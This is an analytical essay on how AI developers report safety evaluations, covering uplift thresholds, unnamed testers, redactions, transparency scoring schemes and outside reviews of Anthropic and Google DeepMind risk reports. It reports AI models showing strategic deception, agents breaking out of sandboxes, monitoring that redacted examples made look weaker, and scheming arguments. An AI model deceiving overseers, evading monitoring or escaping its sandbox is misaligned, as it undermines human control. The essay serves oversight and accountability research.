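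The model counted as giving material uplift if, on at least one measure, the improvement was statistically significant and at least 10% of the scale. It had to meet both conditions for writing a plan from scratch and for improving an existing one. Only the radiological plans met this rule. When the researchers added safeguards and retested the model, it no longer exceeded their thresholds.

Readers can see this rule, so they can dispute it. An attacker needs only one kind of help, so requiring improvement in both is odd. A 10-point increase is also a lot to require when success is unlikely. In biology, one of the average estimates for the chance of mass casualties was just 2.6%, even with the model. That estimate could have risen tenfold, from 0.26%, and still fallen far short of a 10-point increase. The model could still have shown uplift on accuracy or another measure, but not on this one.

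The rule also counts an effect too small for the study to detect as no uplift, whereas Google's safety margin for Gemini 3 Pro works the opposite way. Gupta and colleagues describe the model in the main text only as a "pre-release frontier model", so someone reading a system card can't tell whether these results apply to the model it describes.

The choice of baseline can decide a verdict even when nobody disputes the scores. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) rates its model "Limited" for biological weapons because what it adds is "immaterial relative to the open-weight baseline", meaning models that anyone can already download. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10% of novices complete a task with the tools of 2021, 38% with the best downloadable model and 40% with a new one. The new model adds only two percentage points over the downloadable one, but it quadruples the success rate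 with 2021 tools, which are the baseline in OpenAI's High threshold.

Both comparisons are legitimate. The first measures what this release changes, and the second measures how much AI as a whole has helped attackers. But if every developer uses the first, each release can count as immaterial while the total help to attackers keeps rising. McCaslin and colleagues accept that developers behind the frontier can compare their models with stronger ones, but warn about this "ratcheting". A developer could avoid the problem by reporting the results of both comparisons.

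### Unnamed testers and earlier versions

Some of the most important evidence comes from testers outside the company, and a reader wants to know who they were and what they tested. Google's November 2025 report on Gemini 3 Pro includes outside results for most areas of risk but usually credits them to "third party evaluator(s)", so readers can't tell whether one organisation did the work or several. The exception is a laboratory trial with novices, which Google says Panoplia Laboratories ran.

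The outside testers' missing names matter most where their findings are surprising. They found that the model showed a "substantial propensity for strategic deception in certain limited circumstances". Google's own experts concluded that severe harm was very unlikely because the model was too poor at hiding its actions and understanding its situation. They may well be right, but readers don't know what the circumstances were or whom to ask. Testers used about 75,000 prompts to test for harmful manipulation, and Google reported only that the rate of overtly harmful answers was "low".

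According to *Audit Cards* (2025), a proposal for reporting on the people who evaluate AI, most evaluation reports leave out the evaluators' backgrounds, conflicts of interest and level of access. If a report named its evaluators, readers could look up at least some of this. Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 named METR as the outside tester of AI research abilities. SecureBio has published reports, independently of the developers, on models it tested before release, including GPT-5.5.

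The outside testers of Gemini 3 Pro also worked on what Google calls a "similar earlier version". Google ran its own full set of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear tests on an earlier version too, then did limited extra testing on the final one and found no sign that it needed to repeat the full assessment. The multiple-choice and cybersecurity scores in the report come from the final version.

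This isn't improper, because companies keep improving a model until shortly before release, and expert testing takes longer than an automated benchmark. Google disclosed it and said that the final model showed no "material capability change". Under STREAM, a brief description of the difference between versions is acceptable. But Google didn't say how large a change would have been material. Its routine checks cover general skills such as coding and reasoning, and a reader can't tell whether they would have detected an improvement in laboratory advice, for example. A small table of both versions' scores on the same biology questions would have helped.

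### How far outsiders got with Mythos 5.1

When a report has more detail, readers can examine its verdict, as MCNAIR did for Mythos 5.1. On the public evidence, MCNAIR agreed with Anthropic that the model falls short of the threshold for novel weapons, but it found weaknesses, including that fewer than ten experts may have taken part in the most important sessions.

The reviewers also questioned whether the model had enough resources to show its full ability on an RNA sequence design task. Anthropic had told human participants to spend no more than two to three hours on it. The model got two hours of tool use and one million tokens, which MCNAIR prices at about $50. The reviewers put the pay of comparable scientists at $150 to $250 an hour and estimate that people had 2 to 10 times the model's resources. By cost alone, people would have had 6 to 15 times as much, though cost is a crude way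 to compare a person's effort with a model's. The reviewers recommend giving the model a larger budget, showing how its score changes with the budget, or explaining why the current one is enough.

They could make this argument only because Anthropic had published the limits for both sides. Where the evidence isn't public, they wanted an outside group to verify the key claims. They found no sign that Anthropic had asked one to assess chemical and biological risks before release, though it had done so for some other risks.

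### Which omissions have a good reason?

Developers have good reasons to keep some details private. An attacker might learn something from a sample question or a model's answer, or find a promising approach in a detailed account of what the model does well. If test questions end up online, later models may train on them and score well from memory. Elicitation methods can be commercially valuable, and some also help people get round safeguards. Safety teams also often write these reports under severe time pressure.

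*Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, a March 2025 document from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, sorts the details of biological tests into three tiers. High-level findings, public benchmark results and a study's limitations go in the public tier. In-depth methods and detailed interpretation go to trusted networks, and private question sets and a model's specific weaknesses stay with the fewest people. Some items can change tier depending on what the tests find.

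The table applies the reasons to the details that readers most often miss.

| Missing detail | Reason that may apply | What the developer could still publish |
|---|---|---|
| Sample question | Hazard, or leaks into training | One question with sensitive parts removed |
| Full question set | Hazard, or leaks into training | Number of questions, their format and who wrote them |
| Elicitation | Trade secrets, or help for attackers | Attempts, time and tools, plus an outside body's statement on the rest |
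| Human baseline | Cost, time or legal difficulty | Scores from the benchmark's own paper, or the reason for having none |
| Margin of error and number of runs | None | Both figures |
| Version tested | Time, for not testing the final one | Which tests used which version, and how the versions differ |
| Result that would change the verdict | Need for expert judgement | A set of worrying results, chosen before testing |
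| Outside testers' names | Confidentiality, in some cases | Their expertise, access and conflicts of interest |

The reasons for withholding test details are strongest for the questions themselves and weakest for numbers such as confidence intervals and experts' average scores, which wouldn't help anyone build a weapon. The Forum's tiers are more restrictive than STREAM on interpretation, the category that includes the deciding score. Publishing that score might draw attention to a model that only just passes, but readers already know from the verdict roughly how dangerous the developer thinks the model is.

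A company may want to keep the software it builds around a model for testing as a trade secret, but it can still report how many attempts the model had and how long each lasted. Google did this for Gemini 3 Pro's AI research tests, reporting 16 attempts of two hours each. It also put human results on the chart for those tests, so it evidently had no general objection to publishing a human baseline.

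Release speed is the hardest reason to judge, because it could excuse almost anything. Dhar and colleagues suggest that studies of reporting formats should measure how much effort they take to fill in, as well as how well readers understand the result. When McCaslin and colleagues wrote sample answers, they found that many of their criteria took only a few sentences, and they offer a three-page template. There isn't always time for a new trial with human experts between two releases a few weeks apart. But developers reuse many tests from one model to the next, and the number of questions, the grading method and the experts' scores stay the same. Developers could describe these once, reprint the description in each report, and update the model's scores, the version tested and anything else that changed.

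## What do scoring schemes find, and do they agree?

Few readers have time to check a developer's tests one by one, and published scores could save them the trouble. Four scoring schemes cover most of the leading developers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) grades what companies promise. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) counts what companies disclose about their main model and the business around it. The *AI Safety Index* (Future of Life Institute, 2026) grades a wider range of conduct, including how companies handle incidents and whistleblowers. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) uses language models to grade how complete the documentation is.

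| Scheme | What it covers | Graders | Highest and lowest | Newest edition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framework evaluation | 12 safety frameworks, 65 weighted criteria, 0–100% | Researchers at SaferAI, a risk-management non-profit | Anthropic 34%, Cohere 8% | December 2025; ratings since updated |
| Transparency Index | 13 companies, 100 indicators worth a point each | Researchers at Stanford and three other universities | IBM 95, xAI and Midjourney 14 | Third, December 2025 |
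| AI Safety Index | 9 companies, 37 indicators, F to A+ | Seven outside experts | Anthropic C+, Mistral F | Fourth, July 2026 |
| Transparency Atlas | 50 models, eight weighted sections, 0–100% | Three language models | xAI, Microsoft and Anthropic about 80%, some smaller providers about 40% | 2025 |

Anthropic's scores range from 34% to 80%, but they aren't on a common scale. The 34% comes from comparing its promises with risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The 80% reflects how much text an automated search found on the expected topics.

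### What earns points

*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga and colleagues, 2024) proposed grading frameworks from A to F on seven criteria, but didn't apply the rubric to any company. SaferAI researchers later used a much more detailed checklist, giving each criterion one of seven marks, from 0% for no mention to 100% for an exemplary commitment. Wording such as "we will" earned more than "we may consider". The checklist weights four areas equally: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process.

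The median framework scored 18%. A company that copied the best provision any competitor had written for each criterion would have scored 54%, three times the median. The low scores partly reflect a benchmark that Stelling and colleagues call aspirational. Still, every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it accepts, often because its framework used words such as "severe" and "acceptable" without giving a measurable condition. The word "significant" in Google's reports has the same problem.

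A good score doesn't show that a framework would work. The criteria are about whether a commitment exists, so a company could score well for a clear threshold set far too high. The scores are also out of date, because they cover version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which the company replaced in February 2026. SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute.

The Transparency Index covers much more than danger. Of its 100 indicators, 34 cover what goes into a model, such as training data and computing power, 30 cover the model and its release, and 36 cover its use after release. Five of the 100 deal with risks and five with the safeguards built into the model. IBM scored 95 because it disclosed nearly everything, including the cost of building its model.

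The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025, and Wan and colleagues conclude that transparency has deteriorated. Some of the fall reflects reduced disclosure. AI21 Labs, for example, stopped disclosing its training compute and energy use. But the researchers also kept only nine indicators unchanged and made several others stricter. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) notes that four of the 13 companies were new to the index. The drop is therefore a poor measure of how much companies' behaviour changed.

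In the index's 2025 edition, 12 of the 13 companies published tests of what their models could do, but only four (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) tested for risks before release and published the results at release. Google is not among them, probably because its card for Gemini 2.5 Pro came out weeks after the model. So companies lose points on this index for publishing late, which many readers would want.

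For the AI Safety Index, staff at the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks, collected public evidence up to 3 June 2026 and sent each company a 35-question survey. The experts then graded each company in six areas and could weight the indicators within an area as they liked. The overall grade is the average of the six area grades.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C+ for risk assessment, and the panel mostly criticized the testing itself. No company had run a human uplift trial on the flagship model under review, and almost none had obtained a truly independent review of its safety tests. OpenAI disclosed that its outside testing finished only after a period of broad internal use. These findings help readers judge how much to trust a system card, but the overall grade hides them because it also reflects military contracts and whistleblowing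 policies.

Two of the ten indicators for information sharing are odd choices. One records whether a company answered the institute's own survey, and the other records whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. A company could disagree with that statement and still publish excellent safety reports.

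The letter grades also exaggerate small differences. OpenAI's average is 2.28, listed as a C in the index's main table and as a C+ in the text. A C+ is worth 2.3 on the usual American scale, and the institute apparently used that as the minimum in the table, so OpenAI missed it by 0.02. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported the C. If the institute had rounded to the nearest letter grade, Anthropic would have a B-, and one company, Mistral, would fail instead of three.

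### Why xAI comes both first and last

xAI shows best how much depends on the choice of scheme.

| Scheme | xAI's result | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Framework evaluation | 16% | Joint 8th of 12 |
| Transparency Index | 14 of 100 | Joint last of 13 |
| AI Safety Index | F (0.65) | 7th of 9 |
| Transparency Atlas | About 80% | In the top group |

SaferAI's researchers gave xAI 31% for working out how a model could lead to harm, the second-highest mark, because its framework includes concrete threat scenarios. But they gave it only 5% for treating those risks, the lowest mark of the twelve. They also note that xAI's final framework dropped the specific capability thresholds in its draft, and that Grok 4 exceeded the draft's thresholds on cybersecurity tests.

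The Transparency Index assessed Grok 3, and xAI earned none of the ten points for risks and safeguards. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* reports that the company shared no information about either. xAI's conduct also counted against it in the AI Safety Index. The reviewers cited the reported mass generation of child sexual abuse material with Grok and found no procedure linking a crossed threshold to a release decision. For the first time, xAI also did not answer the survey.

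The Atlas result is much harder to explain, but timing probably accounts for a lot of the gap between 14 and 80. The Transparency Index selected each company's flagship model in May 2025, and xAI's card for Grok 4 is dated August. The Atlas reviewed the November card for Grok 4.1, which covers refusals, resistance to attacks and dual-use risk. A company that starts publishing cards should move up in a scheme that scores documentation. The Atlas's weights favour safety topics, but that can't explain the gap, because xAI scored zero on those topics in the Transparency Index.

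Lenient grading could explain the rest. Meta also scores about 80% in Mamirov and colleagues' chart, while Wan and colleagues gave it one of the ten points for risks and safeguards. Without a human check of the Atlas scores, it is unclear how much of xAI's 80% reflects better documents.

The other three schemes agree more than their scales suggest. All three cover Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI, and put Anthropic first and xAI last among those five. Comparing the five companies two at a time gives ten pairs. The AI Safety Index agrees with the framework evaluation on which company is ahead in nine pairs, and with the Transparency Index in nine. The framework evaluation and the Transparency Index agree in eight.

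Every disagreement between the schemes involves Google. Meta scores slightly higher than Google in the framework evaluation, 21% to 20%, but the older AI Lab Watch ratings gave Google 20% and Meta 5%. Stelling and colleagues explain that Meta's framework makes firmer commitments on modelling threats and on monitoring models after release, while Google often leaves itself discretion. AI Lab Watch also counted work such as published safety research, where Google does well.

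This agreement is weaker evidence than three independent studies would be. The Future of Life Institute took its safety framework indicators from SaferAI and drew on SaferAI's evidence, although its own panel did the grading. That panel still put Google ahead of Meta on frameworks, with a C against a C-. The difference between the two assessments may come from the graders, or from changes companies made to their frameworks before the later one.

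### Changing the weights

SaferAI weights its four areas equally, which is simple but no more correct than other choices. Someone worried about unforeseen dangers might double the weight of risk identification, while someone worried about commercial pressure might double that of governance. The table shows four scores recomputed from the published marks for each area.

| Weighting | Anthropic | OpenAI | Meta | Google DeepMind |
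|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal, as published | 34.3 | 33.3 | 21.3 | 20.5 |
| Risk identification doubled | 32.6 | 33.0 | 21.6 | 20.8 |
| Risk treatment doubled | 35.6 | 34.2 | 21.0 | 21.8 |
| Governance doubled | 37.2 | 33.6 | 20.0 | 18.8 |

Doubling the weight on identification gives OpenAI a score of (2 × 32 + 28 + 38 + 35) ÷ 5 = 33.0, which puts it ahead of Anthropic. Doubling the weight on treatment puts Google ahead of Meta. Both gaps are small enough that rounding in the published marks could reverse them, so each pair is better treated as a tie. No weighting in the table brings Meta or Google close to the top two.

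Weighting matters more in the Transparency Index because so few of its points concern danger. Google ranks above OpenAI overall, but on the ten indicators for risks and safeguards, OpenAI gets 7 and Google 3. Anthropic also gets 7, though it is well ahead of OpenAI in the full index. The biosecurity researcher would be misled if she used the overall ranking to decide whose risk reporting to trust.

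Keeping only the three areas closest to safety reporting (risk assessment, safety frameworks and information sharing) makes a smaller change to the AI Safety Index ranking. When the letter grades are converted to their usual point values, the top four companies stay in the same order. xAI rises from seventh to fifth, with a score of about 0.9, compared with 0.6 for the Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud.

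The Atlas gives 25% of its weight to safety evaluation, 20% to critical risks, 15% each to basic model details and training data, and 10% to intended use. The remaining 15% covers inputs and outputs, hardware and energy use, and risk mitigations, which get only 4%. Within critical risks, cybersecurity is worth 5 points. Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers are also worth 5, so a developer could publish nothing about them and still score 95%.

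The weights also affect which gaps look worst. Mamirov and colleagues report that the 50 models together lost 148 points for missing information on deception, 124 for hallucinations and 116 for child safety. Each topic is worth 4 points per model, or 200 in all, so the models lost 74%, 62% and 58% of the available points. Refusals are worth only 1 point per model, so they would have looked like a minor gap even if no developer had mentioned them, with a total loss of 50 points.

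### How far graders agree

Wan and colleagues report the clearest check on human graders. Two people separately scored each of the 1,300 combinations of company and indicator, and they agreed on 89.4%, up from about 85% in earlier editions. This is good, though it slightly overstates the graders' reliability, because two graders who awarded points at random, each saying yes about 41% of the time, would agree on about 52%.

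The 138 disagreements average about 11 indicators per company. The researchers settled them by discussion, but 11 points is a lot in an index where most companies score between 26 and 46, so exact ranks in the middle of the table deserve little attention.

SaferAI's process had less independent double-checking. One researcher made the first assessment of three areas and another assessed governance, then two more reviewed everything for consistency. SaferAI partly makes up for this by publishing more than 100,000 words of quotations and reasons, so that companies and readers can dispute any mark. It also discloses that it helped write the framework of G42, an Abu Dhabi company that came third with 24%.

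Readers can't check how closely the AI Safety Index's experts agree, because the institute keeps individual grades confidential. Not every expert graded every area. If four experts graded an area and one of them changed a company's grade by a full letter, the company's overall score would move by about 0.04, which is four times the gap between Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud. Removing Anthropic's 0.38 lead over OpenAI would take about nine such changes.

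The panel has both technical and policy expertise, but some of its members also take part in the policy debate. One founded Encode, which sponsored SB 53. This doesn't make her grades wrong, but readers could more easily judge whether such involvement matters if the institute published each expert's grades, even without names.

### Can language models do the grading?

For six companies that didn't submit their own information, Wan and colleagues tried an AI agent built on Anthropic's Claude 4 alongside their own search. On average, the agent missed information that the researchers had found for 8 of the 100 indicators per company, and it found information that they had overlooked for 13.

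The researchers' mistakes were mostly failures to find information. The agent missed information too, but it also returned passages that looked relevant and weren't, and it often took an expert to tell the difference. It did best on topics such as usage policies, where the information was scattered over many pages. It did worse on training data and computing, where finding the answer usually meant reading a few documents closely, such as model cards. Verdicts on whether a model is dangerous are probably closer to training data and computing, since they often depend on a qualification several pages away.

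Mamirov and colleagues automated the whole process. For each topic, their system sends queries to a search service and gives the resulting extracts to three language models. Each model labels the information "detailed", "mentioned" or "absent", and the system uses the majority label. The paper doesn't give a rule for cases where all three models choose different labels.

Scoring 50 models cost less than $3, or under 6 cents each. Based on the paper's count of 23 topics per model, the system made 3,450 judgements at less than a tenth of a cent each. The paper's table lists 36 topics, which would make the cost per judgement even lower. At this price, a regulator could rescore every model each week and see which sections a company had dropped.

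But Mamirov and colleagues report no comparison with human graders. They say they validated the system by running it on many kinds of model, which shows that it can handle different formats but not that its labels are right. Having three models vote removes some random errors but does little about errors they share, such as mistaking a confident paragraph about biological risk for a detailed one. Checking about 100 labels by hand would take a few days and show roughly how often the system is wrong. Until someone does that, the 80% scores are best treated as rough first estimates.

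### Companies' objections and replies

Companies can raise their scores by responding to the graders. After Wan and colleagues sent out their first scores, companies clarified, corrected or updated their disclosures for an average of 18.9 indicators, and scores rose by an average of 9.71 points. AI21 Labs gained 19 points. The increase presumably came partly from correcting the graders' oversights and partly from new disclosures, but the average doesn't separate the two.

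However, the number of companies writing their own reports fell from fourteen for the 2024 edition to seven for 2025. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) records that the researchers prepared the reports for Anthropic, xAI and four others themselves. The companies that wrote their own scored considerably higher. They may be more open, but they also knew where to find their own information.

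Of the companies that declined, one said it didn't consider itself an AI developer, another said this type of transparency was wrong for a business that sells to other companies, and a third said it was too busy. The second reason is hard to accept, since the three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses. Microsoft also declined, but it is in the top group of the Atlas, which scores companies without needing their cooperation.

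Some companies object that disclosure would help attackers. Wan and colleagues acknowledge difficult trade-offs but think their indicator on model theft requires too little detail to do much harm. Anthropic and Google both disclosed enough to earn that point, though they cite security as a reason for withholding other information.

Only Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai answered the Future of Life Institute's survey. The institute acknowledges that it struggles to distinguish poor transparency from poor practice, and that it has to assume companies' official reports are truthful. A company that has good safeguards but doesn't disclose them could get the same grade as a company that has none.

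### A buried result can earn full marks

Most of these schemes award points for public information, no matter where it appears. The Transparency Index gives credit if a developer tested for risks before release and disclosed the results at release. A result on page 79 of a long card earns the same credit as one on page 2. STREAM is stricter because it credits only what is in the report itself.

In the Transparency Index, a company can earn points for information that isn't in its own documents. In 2024, companies used the reports they wrote for the index to disclose new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each. These disclosures benefited the public, but someone reading a company's system card on release day wouldn't know that the missing detail was on a Stanford website.

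The AI agent's results suggest how hard it can be to find information in the companies' public material. The researchers knew what they were looking for and spent weeks searching, yet they missed public information for about 13 indicators per company. Much of it concerned how companies distribute and monitor their models, so these results may reveal little about how hard it is to find a company's conclusions on whether a model is dangerous. Still, a policymaker with an afternoon and no checklist would surely miss more than the researchers did.

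Inconsistent headings are part of the reason. Mamirov and colleagues examined documents for five frontier models and 100 model cards from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and found 947 section names. Information about how to use a model appeared under 97 labels, evaluation under 52 and training under 38. Most of these cards are for ordinary models, so the numbers describe the field better than they describe OpenAI or Google. But frontier companies also use different terms, so a reader who searches for "threshold" in one report may need to search for "Critical Capability Level" in another.

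The Atlas doesn't subtract points for any of this. Its software gathers passages from cards, blog posts and code repositories before grading, so a company that scatters its results over five websites can score as well as one that puts them in a single table. As a remedy, Mamirov and colleagues propose that companies also publish the main facts in a standard format that software can read. With a field for each risk and each verdict, the biosecurity researcher could look up the answer whatever heading the company used in its card.

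Companies can also score well without saying whether a model crossed a risk threshold. The Transparency Index has one indicator for publishing risk thresholds and another for publishing risk tests, but neither requires companies to state that result, which xAI's Grok 4 card left open.

Earlier editions of the Transparency Index came closer to measuring legibility because they assessed whether laypeople could understand a company's description of its risks. The 2025 edition replaced those indicators with stricter ones about which risks the company considered, and the short definitions of its five risk indicators no longer mention lay readers. The new indicators cover more useful facts, but whether laypeople can understand the description was also worth measuring.

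Scoring findability would take fairly little extra work, because Wan and colleagues already assign two people to every indicator. Each could start from the page announcing the model, look for the verdict on biological weapons, and record how many minutes and documents it took to find. A company would get the point only if both people found the same verdict within, for example, five minutes.

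## What have reviewers with inside access found that the public report did not show?

Even a timed search like that would test only what a company has published. Reviewers who have also read the unpublished version can judge whether the public report alone gives a careful outsider good reason to accept the company's conclusion. It doesn't if the reviewers come away more worried than public readers would, or if they agree with the company for reasons the public report left out.

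The best-documented comparisons come from METR, a non-profit evaluation group, and concern Anthropic. The sample is narrow and probably flattering, since a company with more to hide would be less likely to let reviewers in.

### Misalignment, with and without the redactions

Anthropic published its second risk report on 14 August 2026. The report is 186 pages long and covers February to July, according to the blog commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The report explains Anthropic's new misalignment rating of low.

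Anthropic supports the rating with eight claims, listed in the table of contents of its *Risk Report* (2026). One is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to do harm unnoticed. Another is that they are "very unlikely" to have severe misalignment that affects their behaviour everywhere and that Anthropic doesn't know about. Others are about whether monitoring and other safeguards would stop the harm.

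In October, METR published its assessment of this argument, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. They call their review relatively lightweight, but its narrow scope makes their findings unusually easy to compare with what the public could learn. They had nearly the same document as the public, so apart from their expertise, the main difference was the material Anthropic had removed from the public version.

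The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low as of July. But they believed this mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

Readers need to know why a model's risk was rated low to judge whether the rating would still hold for the next model, because some reasons stop applying sooner than others. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has a 50% chance of being misaligned, a 1 in 1,000 chance of being able to cause a catastrophe covertly, and a 50% chance of getting past the safeguards if it tries. The overall risk is 1 in 4,000. If the next model is much more capable and its chance of being able to cause a catastrophe covertly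 is 1 in 10, the overall risk rises to 1 in 40, even with the same alignment training and safeguards.

Examples that Anthropic redacted from the public version also led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The public version included a long appendix on monitoring, with a section on its limitations, but readers would still have come away with too good an opinion of the system.

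Anthropic may have had a good reason to withhold the examples, since details of what monitoring misses could help someone evade it. It could still have told readers, without revealing much, that the withheld examples made the monitoring look worse.

Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but did neither. After the company's comments, METR changed some wording and improved a method but kept all its conclusions. The veto is still worrying, because a company could block the harshest reviews and leave a misleadingly favourable set in public. But Anthropic let a review this critical through, which is decent evidence that it wasn't doing that here.

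### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

The August report also covers whether AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. A large enough speed-up could leave people too little time to notice and fix dangers between one model and the next. In the public version, Anthropic said AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic sounded less certain in the private version. In that version, the company put its central estimate just below two and thought this more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR used figures from the private version to calculate that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

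The public wording accurately described the central estimate but left out almost all the uncertainty. If the estimate of 1.97 had a standard error of 0.3 (a figure invented for illustration), the chance that the true factor exceeds two would be about 46%. Anthropic believed its estimate was probably too high, which would lower that chance somewhat, but not to the level that "not yet" implies.

The difference also affects whether the July models seem to have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, which appears to be roughly a factor of two. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risk from these models was low, but thinks it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Readers would have concluded from the public report that the models were below the threshold, but from the private report that they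 were too close to it to tell.

Secrecy doesn't explain this omission well. Anthropic could redact non-public information from METR's review, but METR still published the 1.97 figure and described the doubts raised in the private version. So by November, at least, Anthropic didn't consider them too sensitive to publish.

Anthropic redacted much of what METR learned about the speed-up. From 12 August to 29 October, METR received benchmark scores for unreleased models and internal training metrics, and talked to researchers who could explain them. Most of the METR staff involved concluded that by October Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They said they wouldn't have been surprised if the figure were 1.3 times or three times.

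Readers can see part of the evidence for that estimate. In METR's main analysis, scores on a composite of many benchmarks rose about 1.9 times as fast as before. Other assumptions about task difficulty gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and METR found that most of them fitted the data about equally well. The benchmarks alone therefore leave the size of the speedup uncertain, and METR also relied on evidence that the public can't see.

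In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR reports that it could share its highest-level conclusions freely, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR lists in a table which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, and notes that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. Two sensible experts could therefore have disagreed about what the material showed, and readers can't tell which of them they would have agreed with.

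Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its scaling policy, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He conceded that the redactions made the work harder for outsiders to check, but defended them by saying that rivals could use the commercially valuable details to speed up their own research. This is a better reason than most for redacting methods, because a lab that copied them would also bring the danger sooner, but it applies much less to an estimate like 1.97.

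### A conclusion that was right for other reasons

In its previous report, from February 2026, Anthropic said there was a very low risk that Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, would cause a catastrophe by automating research in some field. In May, METR (2026) agreed with this conclusion but found that the report didn't adequately support it. METR would probably have disagreed if it had judged only by the evidence Anthropic presented.

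Much of the problem lay in a survey of how Anthropic's staff used the model. METR thought the sample was too small, the answer options too coarse and the framing poor, and its own earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no", which in a survey of 20 people, for example, would be 5% of the answers. METR also objected that Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research a lot before fully automating it.

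METR accepted the conclusion of "very low" risk because of evidence that emerged after the model's release. Its own tests indicated that Opus 4.6 couldn't do research in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported the model automating any of them. The conclusion was correct, but readers had none of this evidence on the day the report came out, and the report's own argument was poor.

METR published two versions of its review, one of the report it first received and one anticipating the changes Anthropic planned to make in the public version. Publishing both was a good decision because a reader who saw only the corrected report would not learn how weak the first one had been.

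METR had more evidence to work with than the report. Its updated review lists material from an earlier review of an Opus 4.6 sabotage report: five passages that Anthropic had cut from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. Outsiders could have spotted a small sample or a badly framed question if Anthropic had published those details, but few of them can expect a company to answer two dozen questions.

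### Four companies in one exercise

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot assessment in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. In the assessment, which covered 16 February to 16 March, METR examined whether AI agents used inside these companies might start operating outside the developers' control, which it calls a rogue deployment.

The evidence in METR (2026) went well beyond that in a typical system card. It included eight open-ended challenge tasks, one of which was to hack METR's own infrastructure, and public information about how AI performs in real use. METR also plotted incidents by how deceptive the agent had been and how far it had knowingly gone beyond what the user wanted, for example by breaking out of a sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it.

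Redactions were much less of a problem than in November. METR stated that, except where the report noted otherwise, no company had removed anything important to METR's conclusions. The topic may partly explain the difference. A list of an agent's misdeeds is embarrassing but doesn't help a rival train a better model, while measurements of what speeds up research might. If so, inside reviews will probably be more open about incidents than about the progress of AI research.

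### What a team found from public documents alone

A team with almost no inside help reviewed a Google DeepMind safety case, a written argument that a risk is acceptable. Google DeepMind had argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the ability to cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its developers didn't intend.

For *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues worked as a team of six, each spending about a day a week on the review for three months. Their only contact with Google was a clarification of the main claim before they started and a chance for the company to comment on a draft near the end.

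The reviewers first read the case separately and noted their concerns. Then they broke it down into claims, arguments and evidence, following a method used in other safety-critical industries. Two reviewers each took one branch of the argument, looked for reasons every step might fail, and criticized each other's work. The team also drew up its own list of ways an internally used model could cause severe harm, and developed the three most promising arguments against Google's conclusion.

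Google argued that a model would need both the stealth of a top human and a basic awareness of its own situation to cause severe harm, and that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one. The argument relied partly on the premise that people working under ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm. Google labelled the support for this premise "threat modelling and examples", but Barrett and colleagues found only a short paragraph of analogy.

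They offered two counterexamples. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost Britain alone an estimated $2 billion or more. In 2012, a bad software deployment at the trading firm Knight Capital sent out more than four million orders in 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million. Neither incident required stealth, only access to an important system and a failure of the usual checks.

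The CrowdStrike case is the stronger of the two, because Knight Capital's loss falls short of the $1 billion that the reviewers set as the financial threshold for severe harm. Both cases were accidents, so they show that ordinary oversight can miss one disastrous change, which isn't quite the same as missing a deliberate plan. But Google's premise was so broad that one good counterexample weakens it.

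The team had much less success with simple factual questions. After studying the safety case, Google's framework and the Gemini 2.5 Pro model card, they couldn't tell whether Google had used the case in deciding to release Gemini 2.5 or had written it only as exploratory research. They also didn't know whether "internal deployment" meant use at Google DeepMind or across all of Google, which has roughly 185,000 employees. Google hadn't specified whether the "AI model" included the tools, memory and guardrails around it.

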